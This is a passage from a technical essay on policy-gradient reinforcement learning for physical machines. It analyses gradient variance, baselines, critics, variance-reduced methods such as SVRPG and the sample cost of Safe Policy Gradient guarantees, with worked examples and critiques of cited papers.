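A policy that suddenly fails late in training isn't proof of a noisy gradient, because several other things can produce the same learning curve.

Adam itself can produce unusually large updates. *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dohare, Lan and Mahmood, 2023), which Han and Yang cite, relates collapse to large Adam momentum. Adam divides the momentum, a running average of the gradients, by the square root of a slower running average of their squares. If the gradients grow after being tiny for a long time, the momentum catches up within about ten updates, while the average of the squares takes hundreds. In the meantime, Adam divides a large number by a small one, and its steps reach about 6.5 times the learning rate. This can happen even with exact gradients, for instance when the policy begins to visit new states.

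If both averages have the same memory, the ratio can't exceed 1, so no step is longer than the learning rate. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) describes an attempt to use this fix. Without it, PPO learned to drive a simulated car, reached an average score of 800 and then became unstable after about 600,000 time steps. With equal memories, it learned faster but also collapsed very quickly. This was one task with little tuning, so it is weak evidence about the fix in general, but it is a reason not to assume that Adam is the only cause.

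*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured how far each update moved the policy. On several simulated robots, the performance of PPO with Adam gradually declined during long training, while the distance between successive policies grew. Limiting the size of the network's weights kept the distance small, and performance continued to improve. The comparison includes only the tasks on which PPO collapsed, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

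The network can also lose its ability to tell states apart. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found that PPO's internal representations deteriorated during training on Atari games and simulated robots. Once they were poor, PPO's clipping no longer limited changes to the policy, and performance dropped and couldn't recover because the network could no longer learn. On a real machine, more trials wouldn't repair the policy, and the engineer would have to go back to a saved copy.

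Sampling error also matters in larger systems, at least as a cause of plateaus. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that in certain settings PPO stops improving because its sample-based estimates of the loss become poor approximations of the true objective during training. A plateau is much less dangerous than a collapse. Running a million environments in parallel is only possible in simulation, so this remedy isn't available to someone with one robot.

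A larger batch helps if sampling error is the cause of the collapse. It delayed the collapse in Han and Yang's experiment, but it has no obvious effect on the mismatch between Adam's two averages.

### Less exploration makes actions safer and gradients noisier

The obvious way to make learning gentler on a machine is to reduce the exploration noise σ. This lowers the risk from each action and raises the risk from each update. For the cart with a disturbance, at θ = −0.5 and with 100 trials per update, the two risks are:

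| σ, in metres | Chance that the noise moves the cart by more than 0.3 m | Chance that the update points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 2 in a billion | 37% |
| 0.02 | practically 0 | 45% |

No row is good in both columns. Keeping σ small and still getting reliable updates requires running more trials or reducing the variance in some other way.

A smaller σ also lowers the limit on the step size. For Gaussian policies, the best formula that Papini and colleagues report for the smoothness constant is L = 2M²R/(σ²(1 − γ)²), where M bounds the length of the feature vectors and R the size of the reward. With M = R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit of 2/L for an exact gradient is 0.01 at σ = 1 and 0.0001 at σ = 0.1. The NSR can grow as 1/σ² as well. If it is already far above the batch size, halving σ divides the permitted step by up to 16: by 4 because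 of L, and by another 4 because of the noise. (This is a worst-case formula. The curvature of the cart's own J doesn't depend on σ.)

Papini, Battistello and Restelli (2020), in *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration*, studied what happens when the algorithm sets σ itself. The usual approach updates σ by following its gradient, as with any other parameter. They call this greedy, because random actions usually reduce immediate reward, while the benefit of exploring comes later. The gradient reflects only this immediate loss, so σ tends to shrink too early, and learning becomes unstable or gets stuck.

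Their alternative, the Meta-Exploring Policy Gradient (MEPG), looks one update ahead. It makes the step for the mean action proportional to σ², so that the steps get shorter as the policy becomes less random. It then adjusts σ to increase

J + α·σ²·‖∇J‖

where ∇J is the gradient for the parameters of the mean action. The added term is the gain that the next step should bring. While the gradient is large, a larger σ allows a longer and more useful step, so it is worth the lost reward. As the gradient fades, so does the reason to explore.

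They tested this on a simulated cart-pole, with 10 runs per method and starting values of σ = 5 and σ = 0.5. Keeping σ fixed at 5 made the policy too random to reach the best performance, and keeping it at 0.5 left too little exploration. The greedy method always reduced σ, and it diverged unless they cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.01. A bonus for randomness prevented the divergence but did not do much better than a fixed σ. MEPG settled on an intermediate σ from both starting points and reached the best performance, though with clear oscillations. They attribute the oscillations partly to noise in the estimated gradient for σ, the same problem that affects the policy gradient itself.

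A more cautious version limits, with high probability, how much performance each update may lose. This reduced the oscillations but made learning very slow. On the cart-pole, it reached the best performance in a reasonable time only when the allowed loss was very large. The largest allowed loss tested was 1,000 per update, which equals the task's maximum return.

The bonus for randomness, usually called entropy regularisation, is the more common solution. Han and Yang show that in linear systems it gives σ a target above zero. For the cart, a bonus of 0.02 times the policy's entropy sets the target at σ = 0.1. But they warn that noisy updates can still push σ far below the target, where the NSR is high.

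In the cart example, the pull back towards the target can be weak. When σ is close to zero, the bonus adds 0.02 to the gradient for log σ. Without disturbances and at θ = −0.5, a batch of 100 trials estimates that gradient with a typical error of about 0.06, three times as large. Over a few updates, this noise can easily outweigh the bonus, although the bonus prevails in the long run. A fixed minimum for σ is cruder but more dependable, because no update can cross it. It also keeps the machine making random movements for as long as it learns.

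### Evidence from physical machines

All the collapses described above happened in simulation. Papini and colleagues are concerned about direct damage to people and property in robotics and autonomous driving, and the 2020 paper warns of unsafe behaviour and unrecoverable costs when a policy departs too far from known ones. Both papers test their algorithms on simulated tasks, so in this work it is an inference that a noisy gradient can lead to a damaged machine. The inference is reasonable, since a physical arm would run a collapsed policy just as a simulated one does, but it doesn't show how often such damage happens.

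Tracing a real accident to gradient variance would be difficult. A robot may fall after an update because it sampled an unlucky exploratory action or because a joint has worn loose. The update may even have been correct, if the reward formula undervalued stability. To show that noise caused the fall, an engineer would have to restore the old parameters, estimate the gradient again from a much larger batch, and check that the update had gone against it. Collecting that batch could take hours or days, and would require a robot that still works and behaves as it did before the accident.

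## What reduces the variance, and does reducing it always help?

Running more trials lowers the variance of a gradient estimate, but it takes machine time and wears the machine. Other methods reduce the variance without more trials, usually by subtracting something predictable from the return or by replacing part of it with a learned prediction. Each method removes only some of the noise, and several add new errors.

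### Choosing a baseline

In the one-step example, subtracting a baseline b from the reward changes the variance to

Var(ĝ) = (m − b)²/σ² + 2k²

With m = 10, k = 1 and σ = 0.1, a baseline of 9 lowers the variance from 10,002 to 102. A baseline of 20 leaves it unchanged, and a baseline of 25 raises it to 22,502, so a bad baseline can be worse than none. A fixed baseline also goes out of date as learning changes the mean reward. When the mean rises from 10 to 11, the variance with a baseline of 10 rises from 2 to 102.

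To find the best constant baseline, write the estimate as (R − b)·S, where S is the score, or the sum of the scores in a longer trial. Its mean doesn't depend on b, so the variance is smallest when E[(R − b)²‖S‖²] is smallest. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[ R‖S‖² ] / E[ ‖S‖² ]

The constant baseline that minimizes variance is an average return in which trials with large scores count for more. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues credit Weaver and Tao (2001) and Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) with showing that the mean reward is generally not the best constant baseline. The same two papers showed that the true value function V(s), the expected return from state s, is generally not the best baseline that depends on the state.

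The cart example, at θ = −0.5 and σ = 0.1, shows how much these differences matter:

| Baseline | Variance, no disturbance | Variance, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106.4 | 242.2 |
| Mean reward | 72.6 | 163.1 |
| Best constant | 45.6 | 136.1 |
| True value function | 8.1 | 98.6 |
| Best function of the state | 8.1 | 98.6 |

The best constant baseline is much better than the mean reward because carts that start far from the target have both large costs and large scores. The value function is better still, since it predicts a separate cost for each start. The best function of the state improves on the value function by only 0.04.

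When the disturbance is present, it contributes 90.5 of the remaining 98.6. A baseline that depends only on the start state can't reduce this part, because the disturbance comes later.

In practice the learner doesn't know any of these baselines and has to estimate them from data, which cancels part of the benefit, as Papini, Binaghi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*.

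### Approximate baselines and small exploration noise

The variance of REINFORCE grows as 1/σ² when the exploration noise σ shrinks. In the linear systems Han and Yang study, an exact baseline prevents this by cancelling the part of the return that depends only on the state, so the variance stays bounded as σ goes to zero. But if the baseline has an error that doesn't shrink with σ, the variance can still grow without limit.

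For the cart, we can calculate both cases. The table also includes an exact baseline with the disturbance, which Han and Yang's systems don't have.

| σ | No baseline | Exact value function | Value function too high by 0.1 | Exact value function, with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 106 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 98.6 |
| 0.01 | 9,388 | 8.0 | 108 | 8,761 |
| 0.001 | 938,000 | 8.0 | 10,008 | 875,000 |

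The error of 0.1 in the baseline hardly affects the variance at σ = 0.1, but accounts for almost all of it at σ = 0.001. A learned baseline that works well early in training can therefore fail later, when the policy has become less random.

On a real machine, the last column is more discouraging than the one before it. Even a perfect baseline doesn't remove the effect of disturbances, so a minimum value for σ is still useful.

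### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline b(s, a) that depends on the action can predict the reward more closely than one that depends only on the state. To keep the estimate unbiased, the algorithm has to add back the mean of what it subtracts:

ĝ = (R − b(s, a))·S + E[ b(s, a)·S | s ]

If b(s, a) is the exact expected reward, the exploration noise no longer contributes to the variance. For the cart without a disturbance, this lowers the variance from 8.1 to 2.0, and the remaining 2.0 comes entirely from the start state. With the disturbance, the variance falls by only 6 per cent, from 98.6 to 92.5.

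Several papers had reported large gains from baselines that depend on the action as well as the state. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker and colleagues, 2018) measured each source of variance on common simulated tasks and found that learned action-dependent baselines didn't reduce the variance below that of a state-dependent baseline. Tucker and colleagues also examined the earlier papers' code and found that the reported gains came from implementation details that differed from the published methods.

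### Critics and advantage estimation

A critic can do more than provide a baseline. If its predictions replace the later part of the return, the noise from later actions and disturbances drops out of the estimate. The usual way to do this is generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts from the temporal-difference error, the amount by which one step went better than the critic V̂ predicted:

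δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The estimated advantage of the action at time t is a weighted sum of this error and the later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the predictions for later states cancel, and the sum equals the observed return minus V̂(sₜ). The critic is then only a baseline and causes no bias. With λ = 0, the estimate uses one observed reward and relies on the critic to predict all later rewards.

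Suppose the critic is off by e(s) in state s. Substituting V̂ = V + e into the sum adds two terms to the advantage estimate:

−e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)·[ e(sₜ₊₁) + γλe(sₜ₊₂) + … ]

The −e(sₜ) term acts as a baseline error, which adds variance but no bias. The bracketed term can add bias because the action influences which states come next. If |e| never exceeds e_max, the bracketed term is at most γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) times e_max.

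For the variance, suppose that with an exact critic every temporal-difference error has variance v. These errors are uncorrelated, so in a long trial their weighted sum has variance v/(1 − γ²λ²). With γ = 0.99:

| λ | Variance of the advantage estimate | Largest possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50v | 0 |
| 0.99 | 25v | 0.50·e_max |
| 0.95 | 8.7v | 0.83·e_max |
| 0 | v | 0.99·e_max |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 removes more than four fifths of the variance, but in the worst case 83 per cent of the critic's largest error then enters the estimate. An error that is the same in every state doesn't bias the gradient, because the action can't change it. The harmful errors make one action's consequences look better than another's.

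Unlike noise, a consistent bias doesn't cancel over many updates. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, actor–critic algorithms whose policy and critic have matching forms provably converge to within some error of a local optimum. The size of that error depends on how well the critic can represent the true values.

Their own method models an unknown part of the gradient formula as a random function (a Gaussian process) and updates this model with Bayes' rule as trials come in. It needs fewer trials and also estimates the gradient's uncertainty with little extra computation. They use this uncertainty to set the step size, which is useful on a machine because the learner can take shorter steps when the gradient estimate is less certain. The method relies on the model's assumptions about how smoothly the unknown function varies.

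### Differentiating a learned value function

All the estimators so far compare returns from different random actions. If the learner has a differentiable function Q(s, a) that predicts the return after each action, it can calculate directly which way to change the action. This is a pathwise gradient:

∇J = E[ ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∂a/∂θ ]

with the average taken over the states the policy visits and the actions it chooses. In the one-step example, Q(a) = c + ka and a = θ + σz, so every trial gives exactly k and the variance is zero. For the cart, an exact Q gives a variance of 2.04 with or without the disturbance, because Q already averages over the disturbance.

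But the learner has to estimate Q. Suppose the reward in the one-step example also has noise with standard deviation ν, and the learner fits a straight line to N trials. The variance of the fitted slope is then about ν²/(Nσ²), the same amount that reward noise adds to the variance of an ordinary likelihood-ratio estimate. The fit removes the terms with m² and k², but it assumes that the reward is linear in the action. To reduce the effect of reward noise, the learner needs more data, for instance from old trials.

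A bad Q can also produce consistent updates in the wrong direction. If the learned slope is −1 instead of 1, the variance with that Q held fixed is still zero, but every update lowers the reward.

*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) compared likelihood-ratio and pathwise gradients on a two-dimensional test function. It used each to move Gaussian distributions towards high values of the function, computing the pathwise gradients through the true function, an accurate learned model and an inaccurate one. The likelihood-ratio updates varied widely and sometimes failed to improve the result. All the pathwise updates varied much less, including those from the inaccurate model, so low variance wasn't evidence that the model was right.

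The same experiment included likelihood-ratio updates that reused one batch for eight steps. Importance sampling greatly increased their variance. Clipping the probability ratios prevented catastrophic instability but didn't reduce the variance substantially.

Pathwise methods usually store large amounts of old experience to train Q. Voelcker and colleagues propose REPPO, which trains Q only on trials from the current policy, with targets that combine several steps of observed reward. A bonus for randomness keeps the data varied, and a limit on each policy change keeps the policy where Q is likely to be accurate. They report strong results across more than 30 simulated tasks, using the same settings for all of them. Simulators can supply the fresh data in parallel, which one physical robot can't do.

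### Group averages in language-model training

Developers also use policy gradients to train language models, where a trial is one generated answer. A critic for such a model can be about as large as the model itself. In *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026) mention the memory and computation a critic needs, and its possible bias, as reasons to avoid using one. They name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as one of the successful methods for reasoning tasks.

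GRPO generates several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Like the batch average discussed earlier, this baseline makes the mean of the estimate slightly too small. A related method corrects this by leaving each answer's own reward out of its baseline, which multiplies the update by K/(K − 1) for a group of K answers.

The standard form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much each prompt counts. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt the model gets right half the time and about 0.1 on one it gets right 99 per cent of the time. Compared with the gradient of the average reward, the division therefore increases the easier prompt's weight relative to the harder one's by a factor of about five. But most small groups for the easier prompt contribute nothing, because every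 answer is right and every reward equals the baseline. With eight answers per group, this happens 92 per cent of the time.

A group baseline requires several trials from the same start state, and returning a robot to exactly the same position is harder than repeating a prompt. The baseline is also noisy. With four trials per start, this noise makes the variance about a third higher than it would be with an exact baseline.

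### Correcting an old gradient estimate

Successive policies are usually similar, so their gradients are too. A learner could spend many trials on one accurate gradient estimate and then use only a few trials at a time to track how the gradient changes. Stochastic variance-reduced policy gradient (SVRPG), the algorithm in the 2018 paper by Papini and colleagues, adapts this idea from supervised learning:

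1. Save the current parameters as a snapshot θ̃. Run N trajectories and average them into a gradient estimate μ.
2. Update the policy with μ.
3. Run a much smaller batch of B trajectories with the new policy θ. From each trajectory τ, compute a gradient estimate g(τ | θ) for the new policy and another, g(τ | θ̃), for the snapshot.
4. Update the policy with v = μ + average of [ g(τ | θ) − w·g(τ | θ̃) ], where w is the probability of the trajectory under the snapshot policy divided by its probability under the new one.
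5. Repeat the previous two steps several times, then take a new snapshot.

The average in step 4 estimates how much the gradient has changed since the snapshot. Its two terms come from the same trials, so most of their noise cancels if the current policy is close to the snapshot. The factor w is an importance weight, like the one used when reusing old trials.

In the one-step example without a baseline, a plain batch of 10 trials has a variance of about 1,000. The table shows the variance of v with N = 100 and B = 10, the batch sizes used in the 2018 experiments. The last column is for a later version that runs each small-batch trial with one of the two policies, chosen at random.

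| Distance between the policies' mean actions | Variance of v, ordinary weights | Variance of v, mixed trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 120 | 120 |
| 0.5σ | 705 | 550 |
| 1σ | 4,540 | 1,470 |
| 2σ | 272,000 | 3,030 |

When the policy is close to the snapshot, 10 new trials give an estimate about as good as one from 80 plain trials. Once the mean action has moved more than about 0.6σ from the snapshot, the correction adds more noise than it removes, so a plain batch is better. In longer trials, the weights multiply across steps. Over 100 steps, the break-even distance is only 0.06σ if the return is constant and the mean action shifts equally in every state.

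In this example, a baseline of 10 would reduce the variance much more, to 0.2 for a plain batch of 10. But the two methods can be combined, because SVRPG works with any unbiased gradient estimator, including one with a baseline.

The 2018 paper proves a bound of the form

E[ ‖∇J‖² ] ≤ (J* − J(θ₀))/(ψK) + ζ/N + ξ/B

where J* is the best possible performance, θ₀ the starting parameters, K the total number of updates, and ψ, ζ and ξ are constants. More updates shrink only the first term. The other two come from the noisy snapshot and the importance weights, so the gradient is certain to approach zero only if both batch sizes grow during training.

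Papini and colleagues compared SVRPG with GPOMDP on simulated tasks, with 10 runs per method. SVRPG learned faster on a cart-pole. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the researchers divided the weights by their sum, which reduces variance but adds some bias. This version of SVRPG did better than GPOMDP for most of training, although the difference became statistically significant only towards the end. Results on HalfCheetah, where both methods also used a critic, were promising but preliminary.

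### Faster rates and their assumptions

The proof for SVRPG assumes that the variance of the importance weights never exceeds a fixed limit. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, call this unrealistic and show how it fails for a Gaussian policy that learns σ. SVRPG weights new trials to match an earlier snapshot of the policy, so the infinite variance described earlier for PPO occurs here when σ shrinks to at least 29 per cent below its value in the snapshot. Learning tends to reduce σ, so this can easily happen unless the algorithm takes new snapshots often enough.

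Their remedy is to run some trials with the old policy, which is still available. If each trial uses either policy with probability one half, no weight can exceed 2. The last column of the table above shows this version. The variance stays finite at any distance, but it can still exceed that of a plain batch. On a machine, the drawback is that about half of the small-batch trials run the old policy instead of the new one.

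The table shows how the number of trials grows for each method as the target ε shrinks. The two columns aren't comparable, and the right-hand one relies on extra assumptions about local optima.

| Method | Gradient length below ε | Shortfall below ε |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE or GPOMDP | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻³ |
| SVRPG | ε⁻¹⁰ᐟ³ | – |
| SRVR-PG and similar successors, with limited weight variance | ε⁻³ | ε⁻³ |
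| N-PG-IGT, without importance weights | ε⁻³·⁵ | ε⁻²·⁵ |
| Mixed trials from old and new policies | ε⁻³ | ε⁻² |
| Methods that also use second derivatives | ε⁻³ | ε⁻² |

At SVRPG's rate, halving the allowed gradient length takes about 10 times as many trials, compared with 16 times for REINFORCE.

Cesani and colleagues proved the ε⁻² rate for mixed trials and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on trial length. For the length of the gradient, the abstract of the 2024 version of *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* describes ε⁻³ as impossible to improve, but the 2026 version proves this only for a setting in which the learner can't see the states or actions and the reward formula may depend directly on the policy's parameters. Whether the limit also holds in ordinary reinforcement learning remains open.

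The proofs for mixed trials also require scores of bounded length. Softmax policies meet this requirement if their features are bounded, but Paczolay and colleagues note that Gaussian policies generally don't. The proofs therefore don't cover Gaussian policies, which are the usual choice for motor torques.

The practical gains have been smaller than the change in exponent might suggest. Paczolay and colleagues describe the improvements over REINFORCE in earlier experiments as modest. Cesani and colleagues tested two algorithms with mixed trials on a cart-pole and Swimmer. The one that updates a running average of gradients reached high returns in fewer trials than GPOMDP, but the other, which occasionally recomputes the gradient from a large batch, was less efficient.

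### Is variance the right target?

Two baselines can give gradient estimates with the same variance and still lead to different policies, as Chung and colleagues found in *Beyond Variance Reduction* (2021). Han and Yang cite this finding among the evidence that a badly chosen baseline can degrade learning. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2022), Mei and colleagues argue that a value-function baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, so that they are less likely to commit the policy to whichever action was just sampled.

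A task with one state and two actions is enough to see how this can happen. Action A always earns 1 and action B always earns 0. The policy chooses A with probability p, and its parameter θ is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so raising θ makes A more likely. The learner uses the natural gradient, which divides the ordinary gradient by a measure of how strongly the parameter affects the policy, here p(1 − p). With a baseline b and a step size of 1, the update to θ is

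- (1 − b)/p after choosing A,
- b/(1 − p) after choosing B.

When the learner starts at p = 0.5, the baselines −0.5 and 1.5 both give a first update of +3 or −1 with equal probability, so the mean and variance are identical. The baselines differ in which action leads to which update. With b = −0.5, the learner always makes the action it has just chosen more likely, and with b = 1.5 it always makes that action less likely.

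With b = −0.5, the learner can get stuck on B. If it starts by choosing B, the probability of choosing A falls to 0.27 after one choice, 0.16 after two in a row and 0.09 after three. It falls so fast that about 24 per cent of runs never choose A. With b = 1.5, the learner can't get stuck on B, but it never settles on A either, because each success makes A less likely.

How often the learner settles on B depends heavily on the step size. With b = −0.5 and a step size of 0.1, fewer than 1 run in 100,000 chooses B forever, because the learner tries A many times before the probability of choosing A can fall close to zero.

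When the baseline is the value function, which here equals p, the update is (1 − p)/p after choosing A and p/(1 − p) after choosing B. Both are positive, so every update makes A, the better action, more likely. But the variance has no upper limit. It rises from zero at p = 0.5 to 97 at p = 0.99, where the rare choice of B produces a very large step towards A.

In this task, learning can fail permanently when the variance is 4, yet a variance of 97 does no harm. Variance measures the average squared error regardless of direction, but an error that reverses a step has a different effect from one that lengthens a step in the right direction.

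The two-action task doesn't justify ignoring variance on a machine, because it leaves out overshooting. Performance in the task keeps rising as θ grows, so no step towards A can be too long. The cart performs best at θ = −1, and a long enough step in the right direction overshoots to a worse policy. The two-action task also has exact rewards. With noisy rewards or an inaccurate value function, some updates would move θ in the wrong direction even with this baseline.

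On a real machine, the chance of an update in the wrong direction and the size of the largest likely step therefore matter as well as the variance. Exploring more to avoid settling on a poor action also has a drawback that the two-action task leaves out. If action B makes the robot fall, a robot using the baseline of 1.5 will keep falling throughout training.

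## Can a learner guarantee that no update makes it worse?

Lower variance makes a bad update less likely, but an engineer may want a guaranteed limit on that probability. Monotonic improvement requires each new policy to perform at least as well as the one before it. If the first policy is safe and the reward accounts for every danger, every later policy is safe too. A learner that relies on samples cannot ensure monotonic improvement with certainty, so the guarantees hold with a probability that the designer chooses.

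### Mixing the old policy with a greedy one

Kakade and Langford started this line of work in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, finds a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. At each step, the machine then follows the greedy policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise, because switching entirely to the greedy policy could lead it into states where the estimates are poor.

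Let Ā be the greedy policy's average advantage over the old one, in the states that the old policy visits, and let A_max be the largest size of that advantage in any state. A slightly simplified form of their bound is

J(new) − J(old) ≥ αĀ/(1 − γ) − 2α²γA_max/(1 − γ)²

The first term on the right is the gain the machine would make if it kept visiting the same states. The second is a penalty, because the new policy changes which states the machine visits. The penalty contains α², so a small enough α always gives a gain if Ā is positive. The best choice is α = (1 − γ)Ā/(4γA_max). With γ = 0.9, Ā = 0.1 and A_max = 1, α is 0.0028, so the machine follows the greedy policy in about one step out of 360.

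Kakade and Langford dismissed policy gradients for exploring too little. In 2013, Pirotta and colleagues applied their idea to policy gradients, deriving a bound of the same form for Gaussian policies and the step size that maximises it. The penalty in this bound contains the volume of the action space, which is infinite unless the designer limits the actions.

That bound also has a gap. As Papini and colleagues point out, the 2013 theorem uses the estimated gradient in its formula but covers only an update along the exact gradient, which no learner can make. *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) adapts the number of trials as well as the step size, but it relies on the same bound. The 2022 algorithm, Safe Policy Gradient (SPG), closes the gap and also covers softmax policies.

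### Deriving a safe update

SPG starts from the smoothness inequality used earlier, by which an update αĝ raises J by at least α∇J·ĝ − (L/2)α²‖ĝ‖². The learner doesn't know ∇J, but it has the exponential error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate ĝ is within e = ε(δ)/√N of the true gradient. When that holds,

∇J·ĝ = ‖ĝ‖² − (ĝ − ∇J)·ĝ ≥ ‖ĝ‖² − e‖ĝ‖

because the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The smoothness inequality then gives

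gain ≥ α‖ĝ‖(‖ĝ‖ − e) − (L/2)α²‖ĝ‖²

The learner can compute everything on the right-hand side. If the error bound e is at least ‖ĝ‖, no step is certain to help. Otherwise the best step size is (1/L)(1 − e/‖ĝ‖), and the guaranteed gain is (‖ĝ‖ − e)²/(2L).

If a learner uses this step size with a fixed batch size, it eventually has to stop or collect more data, because the gradient shrinks during learning until e exceeds ‖ĝ‖. A batch large enough for the last updates would waste trials on the first ones, so Papini and colleagues choose the batch size that gives the largest guaranteed gain per trajectory.

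Let x = e/‖ĝ‖. Then N = ε(δ)²/(x²‖ĝ‖²), and dividing the guaranteed gain by N gives

gain per trajectory = ‖ĝ‖⁴ · x²(1 − x)² / (2L·ε(δ)²)

For a given ‖ĝ‖, this is largest at x = 1/2, so the best settings are

α = 1/(2L) and N = 4ε(δ)²/‖ĝ‖², with a guaranteed gain of ‖ĝ‖²/(8L)

The step size stays constant, and the batch grows as the gradient shrinks. When x = 1/2, the true gradient points within 30 degrees of the estimate. An exact gradient of the same length would guarantee four times the gain.

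### Deciding when to stop sampling

The formula for N is circular because it sets the batch size using ĝ, which is computed from that same batch. SPG avoids this by running one trajectory at a time. After each one, it recomputes ĝ and stops if the number of trajectories so far, i, is at least 4ε²/‖ĝ‖².

Checking repeatedly gives the learner many chances to stop on a misleading estimate. If each check had a 5 per cent chance of error, the guarantee would be weak over thousands of checks. SPG therefore allows the i-th check a failure probability of δₖ/(i(i + 1)), where δₖ is the total failure probability allowed for update k. These probabilities add up to δₖ, so with probability at least 1 − δₖ the error bound holds at every check, including the one where sampling stops.

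The same method works for the whole learning process. If δₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), the probability that at least one update makes the policy worse is at most δ, however many updates there are. If an update does make the policy worse, the guarantee doesn't limit how much worse.

All this depends on a bound in which δ appears inside a logarithm. Chebyshev's inequality would instead give a permitted error of √(V(i + 1)/δₖ) at check i, where V bounds the variance for one trajectory. This error grows with each check, so sampling might never stop.

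Papini and colleagues also claim that the estimate is still unbiased when sampling stops, but their proof relies on a false lemma. According to the lemma, if each term in a random sequence has mean zero given the earlier ones, then the term at which a stopping rule ends the sequence also has mean zero, provided that the expected stopping time is finite and the terms are not too large. A counterexample is tossing a fair coin, scoring +1 for heads and −1 for tails, until the first heads. This meets the conditions, since it takes two tosses on average, but the last term is always +1.

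Averages have the same problem. If the player stops after one toss when it pays +1 and otherwise tosses once more, the mean of the final average is 0.25. SPG stops sampling when ĝ is long enough, so it probably tends to overestimate the gradient's length. The improvement guarantee still holds, because its proof requires only that the error bound hold at every count. A proof that requires unbiased updates wouldn't apply to SPG without a new argument.

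### The price of one safe update

The first test task of Papini and colleagues has one policy parameter, with γ = 0.9, T = 10 and M = R = σ = 1. The formula given earlier for the smoothness constant L gives 200, so the step size is 0.0025. Papini and colleagues' own formula, which Yuan and colleagues later improved to the one used here, would give 1,346. For GPOMDP with δ = 0.05, ε(δ) is 991, so one update needs about 3.9 million/‖ĝ‖² trajectories before any correction for repeated checks.

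| Length of ĝ | Trajectories, one check | Trajectories, a check after each | Time for the latter at 10 seconds each | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39,300 | 243,000 | 28 days | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3.9 million | 32 million | 10 years | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 393 million | 4 billion | 1,270 years | 0.000006 |

The top row is already a favourable case, because the true gradient in this task can't be longer than about 24. Checking after every 100 trajectories, as in the experiments, lowers the 243,000 to about 160,000.

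Loose constants account for most of the trajectories that SPG's bound requires, and the 95 per cent confidence level accounts for only a small share. The variance bound for this task is 197. If the error were normal with that variance, 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000/‖ĝ‖² trajectories, 1,300 times fewer than SPG's bound requires with a single check.

Gentler exploration makes the guarantee even harder to obtain. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 raises L from 200 to 20,000 and multiplies ε(δ) by 10. For the same ‖ĝ‖, each update needs 100 times as many trajectories and guarantees a hundredth of the gain. Longer trials have a similar effect. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the single-check figure rises from 3.9 million/‖ĝ‖² to 31 billion/‖ĝ‖², although gradients also tend to be larger in such tasks.

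On hardware, a batch of 3.9 million trials would wear out 39 of the grippers from the earlier example, and that wear would undermine the proof as well as disrupt the schedule.

At an optimum the true gradient is zero, so ‖ĝ‖ never exceeds e as long as the error bound holds, and SPG samples forever. This is harmless because the machine keeps running its best policy, but the learner can't detect that it has finished.

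### The experiments

In the linear task, the next state is the current state plus the action, and the cost is the sum of the squares of the state and the action. Papini and colleagues ran SPG five times for ten million trajectories each, with an overall failure probability of 0.05. They compared it with the 2017 algorithm and with a version of SPG that used the step size 1/L, the largest constant step that their batch rule makes safe. All three improved throughout.

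SPG learned faster than the 2017 algorithm, mainly because its steps were more than 100 times longer in most updates. The version with the longer step improved sooner, but the original performed better in the end. Ten million trajectories for a policy with one parameter would take more than three years at ten seconds per trial.

These results are a weaker test of the theorem than they seem. The plotted returns run from about −100 to −20, but with R = 1 and T = 10 no discounted return can be below −6.5. The starting policy would get about −100 in an endless trial without limits on the state, so the plot probably shows that version of the task. The learner, however, ran with states and actions clipped between −1 and 1. Even with clipping, the penalty for one step can reach 2, so R = 1 is too low.

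The other task was a cart-pole with a softmax policy, two actions and trials of at most 100 steps. Here SPG had to meet a weaker requirement, explained below, and used the empirical Bernstein bound, which allows smaller batches. It was compared with plain GPOMDP, which used the same step size with a fixed batch of 100 and had no safety guarantee. Over two million trajectories, the versions with looser limits learned faster, and performance never fell below the required level.

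But GPOMDP didn't oscillate noticeably either. Papini and colleagues take this as a sign that their settings are still too cautious. The small step size is a likely reason for the lack of oscillation. For this task the formula gives L = 600M², so α is at most 0.0017 if the features have length 1 or more. With such short steps, updates in the wrong direction do little harm before later ones cancel them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the large batches prevented oscillation.

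### Allowing a limited loss

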